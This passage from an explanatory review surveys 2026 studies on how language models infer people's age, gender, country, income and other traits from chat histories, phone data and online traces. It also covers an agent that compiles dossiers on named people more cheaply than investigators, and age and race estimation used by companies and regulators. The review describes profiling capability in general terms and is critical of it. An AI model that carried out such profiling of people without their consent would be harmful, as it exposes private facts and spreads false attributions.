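PrivacyTrace also required an answer for every attribute, however weak the evidence. Language models make unsupported guesses in ordinary use too. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented people and set them tasks such as choosing a gift or describing the person's flat. On average, 42% of the models' claims about the person went beyond the evidence. About a quarter of these relied on group stereotypes, which sometimes reflect accurate base rates, and the rest had no basis. Someone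 reading a completed profile would have trouble telling the stereotyped claims from the baseless ones.

Duan and colleagues acknowledge that matching population statistics does not make the behaviour in PrivacyTrace realistic, which is the main reason for caution about it. The model that devised the tasks could see the whole profile, so it may have given religious people more religious errands than they have in real life. The same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, also played the users, ran the agent and acted as the main adversary. Three models from other developers did about equally well as adversaries, with success rates between 25% and 28%, so the clues were not specific to DeepSeek. They could still be stereotypes that all four models share. Real errands might reveal less, or they might reveal more because people have habits that a model would not generate.

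### Agents that remember earlier conversations

Many assistants now keep notes on their users from one conversation to the next. Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, asked whether an assistant that consults its notes causes people to reveal more. They took 300 profiles from the 2024 American Community Survey, a large US census survey. Each profile had 24 attributes reported by one respondent, so the combinations were real. The researchers favoured profiles with rare values, so the sample is not representative.

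A language model played each person through 80 sessions with an assistant, which wrote a summary after every session. The experiment had two versions, both using the same series of requests. The assistant could read its earlier summaries during later sessions in one version but not in the other. An adversary then tried to infer the attributes from the full set of summaries.

Averaged over four assistants, the adversary inferred 59.3% of the attributes correctly with memory and 53.3% without. (The score gives less weight to attributes that overlap, such as personal and household income.) The 53.3% is hard to interpret by itself because some attributes have only two possible values and others have more than 200. The six-point difference is more informative because the people and their requests were the same in both versions, so base rates cannot explain it. When a stronger model, Gemini 3.1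 Pro, read the same summaries, the scores rose to 66.3% with memory and 58.5% without.

The simulated users wrote less when the assistant had memory, but a larger share of their replies to it stated a personal attribute. For example, a user might mention changing shifts, and in a later session the assistant would assume that they worked shifts. The user would confirm this and add a detail, which the assistant would also record. In the first session, when there was nothing to remember, users stated an attribute equally often with and without memory. In later sessions, once the assistant had replied, they stated one in 18.5% of their messages with memory and 12.1% without.

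The effect compounds over time. When Kaneko and colleagues removed all the assistant's mentions of certain attributes for ten sessions, users' later disclosures of those attributes fell by about twice as much as the effect on the next message alone would predict.

Refusing to answer could still reveal a user's attributes. In a version where users tried not to state their attributes, those without health insurance declined to discuss it more often than those with it. After a refusal, the adversary's next guess leaned towards "not covered", which exposed some people and mislabelled others. Telling the assistant not to state or assume personal attributes unless the user raised them worked better, reducing leakage to about the level without memory.

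All of these users were simulated, but Kaneko and colleagues also ran a pilot in which eight people discussed their own affairs with an assistant over 30 sessions. The researchers turned the assistant's memory on for half of the sessions and told participants not to state any of eight attributes directly. By the end, the adversary had correctly inferred three to six of the eight attributes for each person. For seven people, these included at least one attribute that they did not remember mentioning. For every participant, more of the correct guesses first appeared in sessions with memory on than with it off. The participants also confirmed the assistant's assumptions more often than comparable simulated users did, so the simulation may understate the effect, though eight people are too few to say by how much.

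## Studies of volunteers' real chat histories, phones and online traces

Kaneko and colleagues' pilot had only eight participants, but three other studies from 2026 tested inference on real data from much larger groups. The volunteers either stated their attributes in advance or checked the guesses themselves, so the results don't depend on what a researcher could work out from the same posts or on a language model's simulation of how people behave.

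### Chat histories with the self-descriptions removed

Organisations that share chat logs usually remove names and other identifying details first, assuming the rest is harmless. Zaman and Garimella (2026) tested this assumption in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, using the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 paid volunteers, of whom 456 lived in India, 206 in Nigeria, 205 in Brazil and 190 in Pakistan.

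Before removing anything, the researchers had a language model look for personal information in all 1.24 million donated messages. It found some in 34.5% of them, most often about work, education, habits or state of mind. Only 1.5% of the flagged messages were mainly about the user's age, and 0.3% about gender. The 34.5% figure may be too high, because the researchers told the model to assume that a question concerned the user unless the user clearly said otherwise.

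For the main test, they used Llama 3.3 70B, an openly downloadable model that newer ones have since overtaken, to discard every message in which users described their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. It would discard a message beginning "As a single mother", for example. The same model then predicted each person's country, gender and age bracket from the remaining messages, without labelled examples. The table gives weighted F1 for these predictions and for two baselines. The trained classifier learned from other volunteers' vocabulary, writing style and topics.

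| Attribute | Commonest value | Trained classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age (4 brackets) | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The language model barely beat the classifier on age, although Zaman and Garimella say it performed well above both baselines. It got gender right for 76% of the volunteers, compared with 66% for calling everyone a man. That gain is smaller than the weighted F1 scores suggest.

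The country score is the most impressive, but the task was easier than it looks. If all the Brazilians wrote in Portuguese, an adversary could label them Brazilian, label everyone else Indian, and score 0.49. The filter's instructions also didn't mention where people live, so a question about bus fares in Lagos could have stayed in the data. Zaman and Garimella write in their introduction that they removed place names and other named entities, but in their methods section they describe using the name detector only to audit disclosures. If the place names stayed in, the country result is weak evidence that writing style and topics alone can reveal a person's country.

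Age and gender are a fairer test of redaction because the filter was looking for them. Llama classified each of these messages as safe individually, then inferred the user's gender from the whole set. Because the same model did both jobs, the result can't be explained by a stronger model defeating a weaker filter.

However, this setup can't show that the remaining clues were subtle. A filter that looks for statements such as "I am a man" might pass a message about "my wife", which would all but reveal the writer's gender. Zaman and Garimella checked 100 of the filter's decisions by hand when choosing a model, but they report no error rate. Their results are good evidence that this kind of redaction fails, but weaker evidence that it fails because style and choice of topic reveal so much.

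They also measured how much history the model needed by running it on the first 5% of each person's messages, then the first 10%, and so on, and noting the point from which its guess stayed right. The median was 5%, the smallest amount they tested, for country and gender, and 70% for age. For someone with 1,000 messages, 5% is the first 50.

Those medians flatter the model, because they leave out everyone it never settled on correctly. They also give it credit for lucky defaults. If it calls a user male for lack of any other evidence and he happens to be a man, he counts as identified at 5%. Accuracy across the whole sample is more informative:

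| History read | Country | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 5% | 59% | 73% | 43% |
| First 25% | 75% | 75% | 49% |
| All of it | 81% | 76% | 52% |

Predictions of gender hardly improved after the first few messages, while predictions of country improved a good deal more. A company that kept only a short stretch of each chat history would therefore do very little to protect its users' gender.

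### Four stereotypes and the people they miss

The model gave a short reason before each guess, and Zaman and Garimella found four recurring stereotypes in 600 of these reasons. The model treated questions about Linux, programming or finance as evidence that the user was a man. It treated advanced technical skill as a sign of living in the West, and fluent English without local slang or currency as a sign of living in the United States. It also associated current software and interests with youth, so it placed people over 45 who discussed 3D modelling in a younger age bracket.

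The errors fit these stereotypes. The model labelled 165 of the 360 women as men, but only 56 of the 697 men as women. Its recall was 0.50 for women and 0.89 for men. For age, recall fell from 0.69 among people aged 18 to 24 to 0.35 among those aged 35 to 44, and the model correctly classified none of the 59 people aged 45 or over. Because that group is so small, the true recall could be as high as about 5%. This failure barely affects the weighted F1, because the group makes up less than 6% of the sample.

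Recall was 0.95 for Indians, 0.75 for Nigerians and 0.53 for Pakistanis. Zaman and Garimella state in their introduction that the model mistook about a quarter of the Nigerians and half of the Pakistanis for Americans or Britons, but their own counts don't support this. The model got the country wrong for 140 Nigerians and Pakistanis, but it named the United States or the United Kingdom for only 113 people in the whole sample, some of whom may have been Brazilian or Indian. The model does tend to default to American, but the precision figures imply that it also labelled roughly 60 people from the other three countries as Indian, the largest group in the sample.

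Stereotypes may not explain all the errors about gender either. The model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, and an adversary with weak evidence will often miss members of a smaller group even without prejudice. Suppose 75 of every 100 people who ask a chatbot about Linux are men and 25 are women. An adversary who knows nothing else about them will make the fewest mistakes by guessing "man" every time, which reveals the gender of the 75 men and mislabels the 25 women.

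The same rule therefore causes both harms, which Zaman and Garimella call exposure and misattribution. Exposure affects people who fit the patterns the model uses, and misattribution affects people who don't. In their data, the people who don't fit include women who ask technical questions, Nigerians and Pakistanis who write fluent English, and older people who keep up with technology.

A wrong guess can still harm people in the second group, even though it keeps their secret safe. An advertiser or employer who acts on the guess will treat the female programmer as a man, and she may never learn why she saw one offer and not another. She also can't easily correct a label that she doesn't know exists. Zaman and Garimella did not measure these consequences, so how often they occur is an open question.

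### Chats compared with searches and videos

Of the Indian volunteers, 212 also donated their Google searches, YouTube searches and video watch histories, and answered further questions about themselves. The model made the same kind of predictions from each source. Zaman and Garimella had also asked about caste, but they did not have the model predict it because they feared this would legitimise automated caste profiling. The table again gives weighted F1.

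| Source | Age | Gender | Religion | Education | Monthly income | Vote in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Google searches | 0.44 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| YouTube searches | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Videos watched | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.29 |

Chats were the best source for age, education and voting, and searches for the other three. Videos were usually the worst, perhaps because people search deliberately but watch whatever comes up, or share an account with their family. YouTube searches revealed religion because many people looked up particular prayers and rituals. The model did not identify any of the 18 people aged 45 or over from any of the four sources.

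Zaman and Garimella don't give baselines for this part of the study, which makes the scores hard to interpret. Since 174 of the 212 volunteers were men, always guessing "man" would score 0.74 for gender. If about 80% of the volunteers were Hindu, as in India's population, always guessing "Hindu" would score 0.71 for religion, the same as the model scored from the chats. The comparison between sources is more reliable than the individual scores because every source was tested on the same people and attributes.

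Income was hard to infer from any source, as it had been from Facebook likes and ads. The best score was 0.62, from Google searches, even though the model had only four brackets to choose from. Well-off people mostly searched for ordinary things, such as directions and help with their children's homework, so the model often placed them in a middle bracket of 20,000 to 50,000 rupees a month. Students and people on low incomes looked up expensive products and professional certificates, so the model overestimated their incomes. Gender stereotypes led to errors here too. The model mislabelled women who searched for motorcycles or whisky and men who looked up romantic Bollywood songs.

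### What a phone gives away

A phone holds more varied data than a chat history. For *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) built Priva-See, an app that asks for access to a person's contacts, calendar, location and photos, and on iPhones, reminders. They paid 465 adults in the United States $15 each to install it. The app uploaded up to thousands of contacts and calendar entries, the phone's current location and only ten photos, chosen as likely to be revealing. Two openly available language models then drafted inferences about the owner, and the system chose the five that seemed most sensitive, specific and likely to be true.

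About a quarter of the inferences concerned location and 17% concerned money. Another 8.5% were about medical conditions, 4.5% about religion and 1.4% about sexual orientation. Some came almost directly from the data, as when a calendar entry for an ultrasound suggested a pregnancy. Others relied on population patterns, such as a guess that someone was probably a Democrat because of how their neighbourhood votes. Participants judged the results as follows:

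| Participant's verdict | Share of inferences |
|---|---|
| Accurate | 48.8% |
| Somewhat accurate | 16.7% |
| Neither | 3.6% |
| Somewhat inaccurate | 13.1% |
| Extremely inaccurate | 17.8% |

Radway and colleagues contrast this with an earlier finding that big data brokers were right only 24.4% of the time about people's gender and age group. The two figures are not comparable, because the brokers had to answer a fixed question, while Priva-See could choose what to make claims about, and some of its claims were vague enough to fit many people. Nearly a quarter referred to "you or someone close to you". One described the owner as a suburban homeowner on a moderate to high income, "likely with dependents".

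A better baseline would have been to show each participant some inferences the system had made about somebody else and count how many they called accurate. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the 48.8% depended on data from the phone. The more specific successes are harder to dismiss. The system correctly identified one participant's ADHD and the drug they took for it, and found another's car insurance policy number.

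Radway and colleagues regard their results as a lower limit on what a company could do, since they allowed only ten photos and about three minutes of computing for each person. A company with more data and newer models would probably do better on the same inferences. But the system showed participants only its five most promising inferences, and a company filling in every field of a profile would have to include less promising ones.

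The most common error was a wrong assumption about income, which made up a third of the inaccuracies participants described. The system tended to assume that people who lived in rich areas were rich. Another 19% of the inaccuracies were about timing, such as treating a past activity as current, and 12% attached a true fact to the wrong person. For instance, the system inferred from photos of someone beside a horse that the phone's owner rode or owned one, but the person in the photos was the phone owner's daughter.

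That last kind of mistake also reveals information about the daughter, who had not agreed to anything. About 10% of the inferences concerned the participant's family or relationships, and 2% concerned a child. An advertiser might still find the mistaken inference useful, since a parent may well pay for the riding lessons.

### How people react to guesses about themselves

In Radway and colleagues' study, participants were comfortable with 66% of the inferences they called accurate, but with only 27% of those they called extremely inaccurate. The overall correlation between accuracy and comfort was weak (0.26). By contrast, earlier research on Google's advertising profiles had suggested that people find accurate guesses creepy and wrong ones a relief.

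One reason is that many accurate inferences were harmless, such as a job the participant already listed on LinkedIn. People who disliked an accurate inference usually said the subject was private. One participant, whose phone revealed a connection to addiction recovery, worried about exposing friends in recovery. People may also have been readier to call an inference wrong if they disliked it, since the same person gave both ratings.

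Reactions to errors depended on who might believe them and whether they were flattering. One participant whose income the system had overestimated feared that the tax authorities or a burglar might make the same mistake. Another was happy to be thought rich. People may therefore not welcome every defence that makes guesses about them less accurate.

Before and after using the app, participants rated how comfortable they would be giving a social media company access to their photos, location, calendar and contacts. Comfort fell for all four. It fell most for photos and least for contacts, which people had already been reluctant to share. The drop was largest among people who had received accurate inferences that made them uncomfortable. At the end, 52% said they would change their behaviour and 28% said they would not. About a quarter of those who would not said they were already careful.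 Thirteen people said they had become more willing to share.

Participants stated these intentions to researchers who were obviously interested in privacy, minutes after seeing a machine guess private information about them. Radway and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have exaggerated their concern. The researchers had no comparison group that answered the questions twice without seeing any inferences, and they did not check later whether anyone had changed their phone settings. The study shows that concrete examples change what people say about permissions, but it can't show how long the effect lasts.

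### Dossiers on named people

In both of these studies the volunteers handed over their data. Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, asked what an adversary could find without that help. They built an AI agent that investigates a person and writes a dossier, using only sources that anyone can query online. They worry that ordinary people's privacy has depended on the effort needed to profile them. The facts may be online, scattered over many sites, but few people were worth the hours it would take to collect them.

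To measure that cost, they compared the agent with professional investigators on intrusive questions about consenting volunteers' families, relationships and whereabouts. The agent did as well at an 18th of the price. According to 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese press report on the study, three experienced private investigators and the agent researched seven volunteers and answered 88 questions in all. The investigators could use both their professional tools and AI. After about four hours on a case, they scored 55% on average, at a cost of $284. The agent reached 55% for $16, and 78% when allowed to continue until it had spent about $70.

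Seven volunteers is a very small sample, and people differ greatly in how much can be found about them. The test also covered only online research, whereas a real investigator can telephone a neighbour or visit an address. But the cost gap is so wide that the main conclusion would hold even if the estimates were off by a good deal. If the agent had needed five times as much money to match the investigators, it would still have cost less than a third of what they did.

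Unlike Zaman and Garimella's results, these scores can't depend much on population patterns, because a stranger's home address can't be guessed from a base rate. The agent sometimes inferred things about a volunteer that no single source stated, but it did so by combining facts about that person. It can therefore expose people who fit no stereotype. According to 爱范儿, the agent also found the address of one volunteer who was sure it did not appear online.

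The larger part of the study was about how people rated their own dossiers. The agent investigated about 140 volunteers, again according to 爱范儿, and produced an average of 12,800 words and 12 photos on each, for about $100. Of these volunteers, 89 read their whole dossier and assessed it:

- They gave it an average of 8.2 out of 10 for accuracy.
- 80% found at least one thing in it that shocked them.
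- 97% found at least one error.
- 27% thought that it could seriously harm them or someone close to them.

The volunteers' median guess was that a person would need 30 hours to do the same work, which would cost about $2,200 at the investigators' rates. Most people, however, have little idea how long such work takes.

Dossiers this long can be highly accurate and still nearly all contain errors. If a dossier made 300 separate claims, each with a 99% chance of being true, 95% of dossiers would contain at least one mistake. Some of the mistakes were comic, as when the agent found a Facebook account that a family had set up for their cat and listed the cat as the volunteer's sister. Others were more serious. The agent wrongly accused one participant of exaggerating their achievements, which the participant thought could end a career. Volunteers judged that 13% of the false statements they assessed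 could do major harm.

The agent correctly inferred that one man had had an affair, which he thought he had hidden well, by working out when his past and present relationships began and ended and finding that they overlapped. A dossier like his also makes misattribution more dangerous, because a reader who can confirm a dozen surprising facts has little reason to doubt another. The same person can easily suffer both exposure and misattribution from a dossier, whereas with guesses based on stereotypes these harms mostly fall on different people.

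One volunteer also let the researchers plant false clues online, including a changed birth year and a made-up girlfriend thanked in a paper's acknowledgements. The agent noted in its dossier that the target seemed to be deliberately obscuring the record. Only the made-up girlfriend had any effect, and that was just a 5% increase in the agent's costs. A single case proves little, but it suggests that a few small lies offer little protection against an adversary that cross-checks sources.

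Afterwards, 42% of participants thought AI assistants should usually refuse to profile people, and 14% thought they should usually help.

### The people who did not volunteer

All three studies needed consent, and people who consent to this kind of study are unusual. Zaman and Garimella's volunteers were younger, more technical and more fluent in English than most people in their countries. The researchers suspect that this made them easier to profile. But it may also have made some errors more common, because the stereotype that technical people are male is wrong more often in a sample with many technical women.

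In the phone study, 29% of participants earned less than $25,000 a year, compared with 8% of Americans generally, according to the researchers. A system that tends to overestimate income will do so more often in a low-income group, so wrong guesses about income might make up a smaller share of the errors in a more typical sample.

About half of the eligible people whom Radway and colleagues approached did not accept or consent. The app required access to at least ten photos and 30 contacts, and anyone with a strong reason to keep those private would have refused. The researchers found it reassuring that, on a standard questionnaire, those who stayed were about as concerned about privacy as participants in earlier studies, but those earlier participants had also volunteered for research.

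The same goes for the dossiers. Someone hiding from a violent former partner has more to lose than almost anyone if a dossier contains their correct home address, and very little reason to let a research team look for it. Such a person may leave fewer traces than the volunteers did, which would make the agent less successful, or friends and relatives may leave traces of them. The volunteers' ratings can't show which is more common, and the 27% who foresaw serious harm may be a poor guide to how many people outside the study would have reason to fear it.

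## Systems in use that estimate age and race

Companies and regulators also infer the demographics of people who, unlike the participants in those studies, never agreed to take part in one. Sometimes they do this to protect those people. Companies that run chatbots and social networks estimate users' ages to treat minors differently from adults. Regulators and lenders estimate race to find out whether some groups get loans on worse terms than others.

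### Guessing who is a minor

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the clues as how long an account has existed, the times of day when the user is usually active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. The help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics the user talks about. OpenAI does not disclose how much each clue counts.

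The stated age is only one clue among several, so the system can classify someone as a minor even if they gave an adult's date of birth when they signed up. The prediction can also change, so a person who has used the adult version for months may lose it. When OpenAI is unsure of someone's age or has too little information, it defaults to what it calls a safer experience.

Since August 2026 that experience has been ChatGPT for Teens. It reduces content such as graphic violence, risky viral challenges, sexual or romantic role play and advice that promotes unhealthy dieting. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the chatbot also must not use romantic language or imply that it has feelings. The account stays open and has no ads.

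An adult placed under the restrictions by mistake gets an email and a prompt to verify their age through Persona, an outside company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both. A selfie alone only produces another estimate. *Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) describes US government tests in which even the best program was wrong by about three years on average. Persona deletes the images within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate. Once Persona confirms that the user is an adult, OpenAI lifts the restrictions and stops predicting that person's age.

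Meta has a similar system for Instagram and announced on 9 November 2026 that it was extending the system worldwide. Meta already used it in the United States, Australia, Canada and the UK, and in May had announced an expansion to the EU and Brazil. According to EconoTimes' *Meta Expands Instagram AI Age Estimation to Teens Worldwide* (2026), Meta expects to move millions more teenagers into Teen Accounts, which limit who can message them and filter what they see. As with ChatGPT, they can be moved even if their profile gives an adult birth date.

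Meta has more data to work with than OpenAI. Meta's *New AI-Powered Age Assurance Measures to Place Teens in Age-Appropriate Experiences* (2026) describes searching posts, comments, bios and captions for clues such as birthday celebrations and school grades, and scanning photos and videos for signs of age. In July, Meta added a correction saying that the scan uses no biometric data and does not identify anyone. ABC News' *Social media companies are trying harder to know which users are kids* (2026), an Associated Press report, adds other clues, namely which posts people linger on, who their friends are and when they log in, since someone who is always offline during school hours is probably at school.

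Meta does not allow children under 13 on Instagram. If it believes a user is under 13, it deactivates the account and deletes it unless the owner proves they are old enough. Under a legal settlement reached in August 2026, it will also check the ages of that user's friends.

How a wrongly flagged adult can correct the error is less clear at Instagram than at OpenAI. Ruchica S (2026), in *Instagram’s AI Thinks You’re a Teen. How Do You Prove It Wrong?*, advises following the instructions in Instagram's notice, or reporting the problem through the app if there was no notice. Correcting a birth date is a separate process from challenging the label. Meta asks anyone who changes their listed age from under 18 to over 18 for an identity document or a face scan by the company Yoti.

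### How often the guesses are wrong

Neither OpenAI nor Meta appears to have published an error rate for these systems. Meta says that AI judges reports of underage users more accurately than human reviewers alone, but it gives no figures.

The only available error rate for OpenAI's age-detection system is second-hand. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the system had at times mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. With roughly 100 million underage users a week, that would be 12 million people. The figure dates from early in the rollout, when OpenAI was planning an "adult mode" with erotic chats, which it postponed indefinitely in March 2026. It doesn't include adults mistaken for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports complaints from adults stuck in teen mode, but complaints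 can't show how many adults are affected.

That missing number matters because most users of a general service are adults. Suppose minors own 5% of a service's 100,000 accounts. Its system catches 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. It flags 4,500 minors and 4,750 adults, so slightly more than half of the people it restricts are adults.

That share depends heavily on how many of the accounts belong to minors. If minors owned 20% of the accounts, the same system would flag 18,000 minors and 4,000 adults, so adults would make up less than a fifth of the people it restricted.

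The company can also reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. With a stricter cut-off for flagging users as minors, one that caught 70% of minors and wrongly flagged 1% of adults, the service in the first example would restrict 950 adults by mistake instead of 4,750, but would miss 1,500 minors instead of 500. OpenAI's policy of defaulting to the teen version when in doubt has the opposite effect, missing fewer minors but restricting more adults by mistake.

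Companies can't easily measure these errors, since they know a user's true age only if the user proves it. Appeals come mainly from adults who want their access back. A 15-year-old whom the system takes for an adult has no reason to complain. An adult who doesn't notice the restrictions or won't send a selfie looks the same to the company as a correctly identified minor. Counting successful appeals would therefore understate both kinds of error.

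The closest public evidence on guessing age from chats comes from Zaman and Garimella, whose language model put only about half of their volunteers in the right age bracket. But all of those brackets were for adults, and the model lacked the other signals OpenAI uses. Telling a 14-year-old from a 40-year-old should be much easier than telling a 30-year-old from a 40-year-old, though people within a few years of 18 are hard to classify.

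### A limit on one kind of error

The August settlement, between Meta and the attorneys general of 52 US states and territories, sets the first targets for accuracy that Meta will have to meet. EFF (2026), a digital rights group that opposes the settlement, reproduces the relevant clauses. They cap the share of minors whom each method may mistake for adults:

| Method | Ages 13–15 | Ages 16–17 |
|---|---|---|
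| Commercial products, after one year | 3% | 10% |
| Meta's own methods, after one year | 7% | 14% |
| Meta's own methods, after two years | 5% | 10% |

The caps exclude minors who deliberately trick the check. The hypothetical system above, which missed 10% of minors, would meet the cap for 16- and 17-year-olds after two years but not the caps for younger teenagers.

There is no cap on the share of adults whom Meta may mistake for minors, so a system that labelled every user a minor would meet all the targets. Meta would never do this, because it would drive away its adult users. But if a method narrowly misses its target, the easiest fix is to lower the cut-off and flag more people of every age, and the caps do not discourage this.

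In the states covered, an adult flagged as a teenager will face the same limits as teen users, who will get two hours a day on Instagram and Facebook combined, not counting long videos. Between midnight and six in the morning, they will be able to use only messaging. Meta must offer a conspicuous way to appeal to people who say it has misjudged their age, and must give reasons for its decisions.

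### Whether to check everyone's age

The case for age prediction starts with children lying about their age. A service that accepts every stated birth date can protect only the children who are honest, and as the Associated Press report points out, protections are of little use if Meta can't tell which users are children. The usual alternative is to ask everyone for identification, which many people don't want to give to a large technology company. Prediction spares most of them this request. In the example with 100,000 accounts, 90,250 adults would never have to prove their age.

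EFF objects that the settlement makes Meta assess every user's age and gives adults nothing in return. It considers this a threat to anonymity and privacy. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, quoted by Fortune (2026), welcomed the extra controls for families but warned that the settlement would "subject all users to invasive age assurance". Users whom Meta has already accepted as adults may have to go through another check if their behaviour later starts to look young.

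EFF also finds gaps in the settlement's rules on deleting data. The settlement gives Meta "a reasonable period" to delete data it collects solely to check ages, but does not define that period. The deletion rules do not apply to the result of the age check, so Meta can keep the inferred label of "teen" or "adult".

Which side is right depends partly on the alternative to prediction. Predicting age is more intrusive than taking people's word for it, but less intrusive than demanding a passport from everyone, and it mostly reuses records that the company already keeps. However, the burden falls unevenly. An adult whom the system misjudges has to choose between a version made for children and handing over a selfie or an identity document, which discloses more than stating their age would have. Without the missing error rate, we can't tell how many people face that choice, so it is hard to accept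 on the companies' word alone that the benefits outweigh the harms.

### Estimating race from a surname and an address

Race is often missing from a profile for legal reasons. US lenders generally may not ask about an applicant's race, except for mortgages, where they must. This makes it harder for a lender to discriminate on purpose when it offers a car loan or a credit card, but it also means that nobody can look up whether Black borrowers pay more on these loans than White borrowers with similar finances.

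The usual way to fill the gap is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which Elliott and colleagues described in 2009 for research on health care. It combines two sets of census figures, the racial breakdown of each common surname and the number of people of each race in each small area. In the 2010 census, about 48% of people called Williams were Black and 46% were White, so the name by itself is little help in telling the two apart. The address often settles it. The formula is

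Pr[r | s, g] = Pr[r | s] × Pr[g | r] ÷ Σₖ (Pr[k | s] × Pr[g | k])

where r is a racial group, s is the surname, g is the area, and the sum runs over all the groups k. Pr[g | r] is the share of the group's whole population that lives in the area.

Suppose there are only two groups, A and B, and 60% of people with the applicant's surname belong to A. The applicant's area is home to 0.1% of all members of A and 0.4% of all members of B. Combining surname and address gives A a weight of 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and B a weight of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The probability that the applicant belongs to A is 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.16), or about 27%.

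The area's own racial mix is the wrong figure to use here. Suppose A has 10 million members in the country and B has 2 million, and the area contains 10,000 people from A and 8,000 from B. Although most residents belong to A, living there is evidence for B, because A outnumbers B by five to one nationally but only five to four in the area. The 60% from the surname already reflects A's larger size, so multiplying by the local mix would count that twice and give 65% for A.

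BISG assumes that, within a racial group, people's surnames have no bearing on where they live. This is only roughly true. Americans with Vietnamese surnames and those with Indian surnames often live in different places, but the census counts both as Asian. The method also assumes that applicants are typical of their neighbourhood, although people who apply for a loan may be richer or poorer than their neighbours.

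A 27% chance is a poor basis for a claim about one applicant, but testing for discrimination requires only totals. If the probabilities are sound, about 273 of every 1,000 such applicants belong to A. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces US lending law, and the Justice Department used estimates of this kind in a 2013 case against Ally, a car-loan company. They alleged that Black, Hispanic and Asian borrowers had paid higher mark-ups than White borrowers, and Ally agreed to pay $98 million.

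Meta adopted BISG in 2023 after a settlement with the Justice Department over housing ads. It compared the estimated racial mix of the people who saw an ad with the mix of those eligible to see it, and adjusted delivery if the two differed. It added differentially private noise to the totals.

### How errors in the estimate distort the gap

A test for discrimination can be wrong even when its probabilities of group membership are accurate. In a hypothetical example, a lender has 1,000 applicants from the north of a city, 80% of them from group A, and 1,000 from the south, 80% of them from group B. The lender knows these percentages but not any applicant's group. In the north it approves 80% of group A and 70% of group B. In the south it approves 60% of group A and 50% of group B. The tester can see only the overall approval rates, which are 78% in the north and 52% in the south.

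One method assigns each applicant to the more likely group, so all northerners count as A and all southerners as B. Another splits each applicant between the groups, so a northerner counts as 0.8 of a person in A and 0.2 in B.

| Method | Approved, A | Approved, B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True figures | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
| Likelier group | 78% | 52% | 26 points |
| Split by probability | 72.8% | 57.2% | 15.6 points |

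Jiahao Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019) explained both errors in *Fairness Under Unawareness*. Assigning people to their more likely group exaggerates the gap here because A's average then leaves out the members of A who live in the south, where approvals are lower for everyone. If the lender instead approved 80% of A and 60% of B in both halves of the city, the same method would understate the gap as 12 points rather than 20.

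Splitting people by probability amounts to assuming that, within each half of the city, both groups have the same chance of approval. If Y is 1 for an approved applicant and 0 otherwise, and Z stands for the facts behind the estimate, such as the address, then the error in A's approval rate is

−E[Cov(A, Y | Z)] ÷ Pr[A]

The covariance measures how strongly belonging to A is associated with being approved among people who share an address. In the example it is 0.016 in both halves. Dividing by A's share of the applicants, 0.5, gives 0.032, which is the 3.2 points by which the method underestimates A's approval rate. The method therefore misses the difference in approval rates between neighbours of different races, which is the part of the gap that looks most like discrimination.

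Chen and Kallus's team found the same pattern in a public set of mortgage applications in which the applicants' race was known. Assigning each person to a single group generally overstated the gap between groups, and the size of the error depended heavily on how confident the tester had to be before assigning anyone. Dividing each person across the groups by probability tended to understate the gap. A regulator and a lender could therefore start from the same estimates, use different but respectable methods, and reach different conclusions.

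In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, Kallus, Mao and Zhou examined what a tester can know for certain from one data set that links addresses to outcomes and another that links addresses to race. However large the two data sets are, they generally determine only a range for the gap in outcomes between racial groups. The three researchers showed how to calculate the narrowest possible range.

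For the invented lender, the gap in approval rates could be anywhere from 66 points in A's favour to 14 points in B's. A leads by 66 points if all 780 approved northerners belong to A, as do 200 of the 520 approved southerners. B leads by 14 if every northern member of B gets a loan and no southern member of A does. Neither extreme is plausible, but ruling them out requires an assumption about how the lender behaves, which is what the test was supposed to reveal. Better proxies narrow the range more than larger samples do. If the north were 98% A and the south 98% B, with the same numbers of approvals, the gap would be between 22 and 30 points in A's favour.

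### Testing without asking

Some researchers have tried to make decisions fairer without estimating anyone's race. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) surveys these methods along with those that rely on proxies. One method trains a model to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst, without data on who belongs to that group. However, the worst-served group may be a collection of unusual cases that the model happened to get wrong rather than a disadvantaged community.

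Another approach, individual fairness, requires similar people to get similar decisions:

difference between two decisions ≤ L × difference between the two applicants

where L is a constant that sets how strict the rule is. Someone then has to define how different two applicants are. If they count people from different neighbourhoods as different, the rule permits a lender to treat a mostly Black area worse than a mostly White one. If they don't, they have already decided that location should not matter.

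Wang and colleagues repeat the earlier work's warning that a weak or misleading proxy can make bias look smaller or larger than it is. Several newer methods account for how certain each person's estimate is, instead of treating every guess as a fact. This should help, but it can't recover the difference between neighbours of different races if the data contain no one whose race is known.

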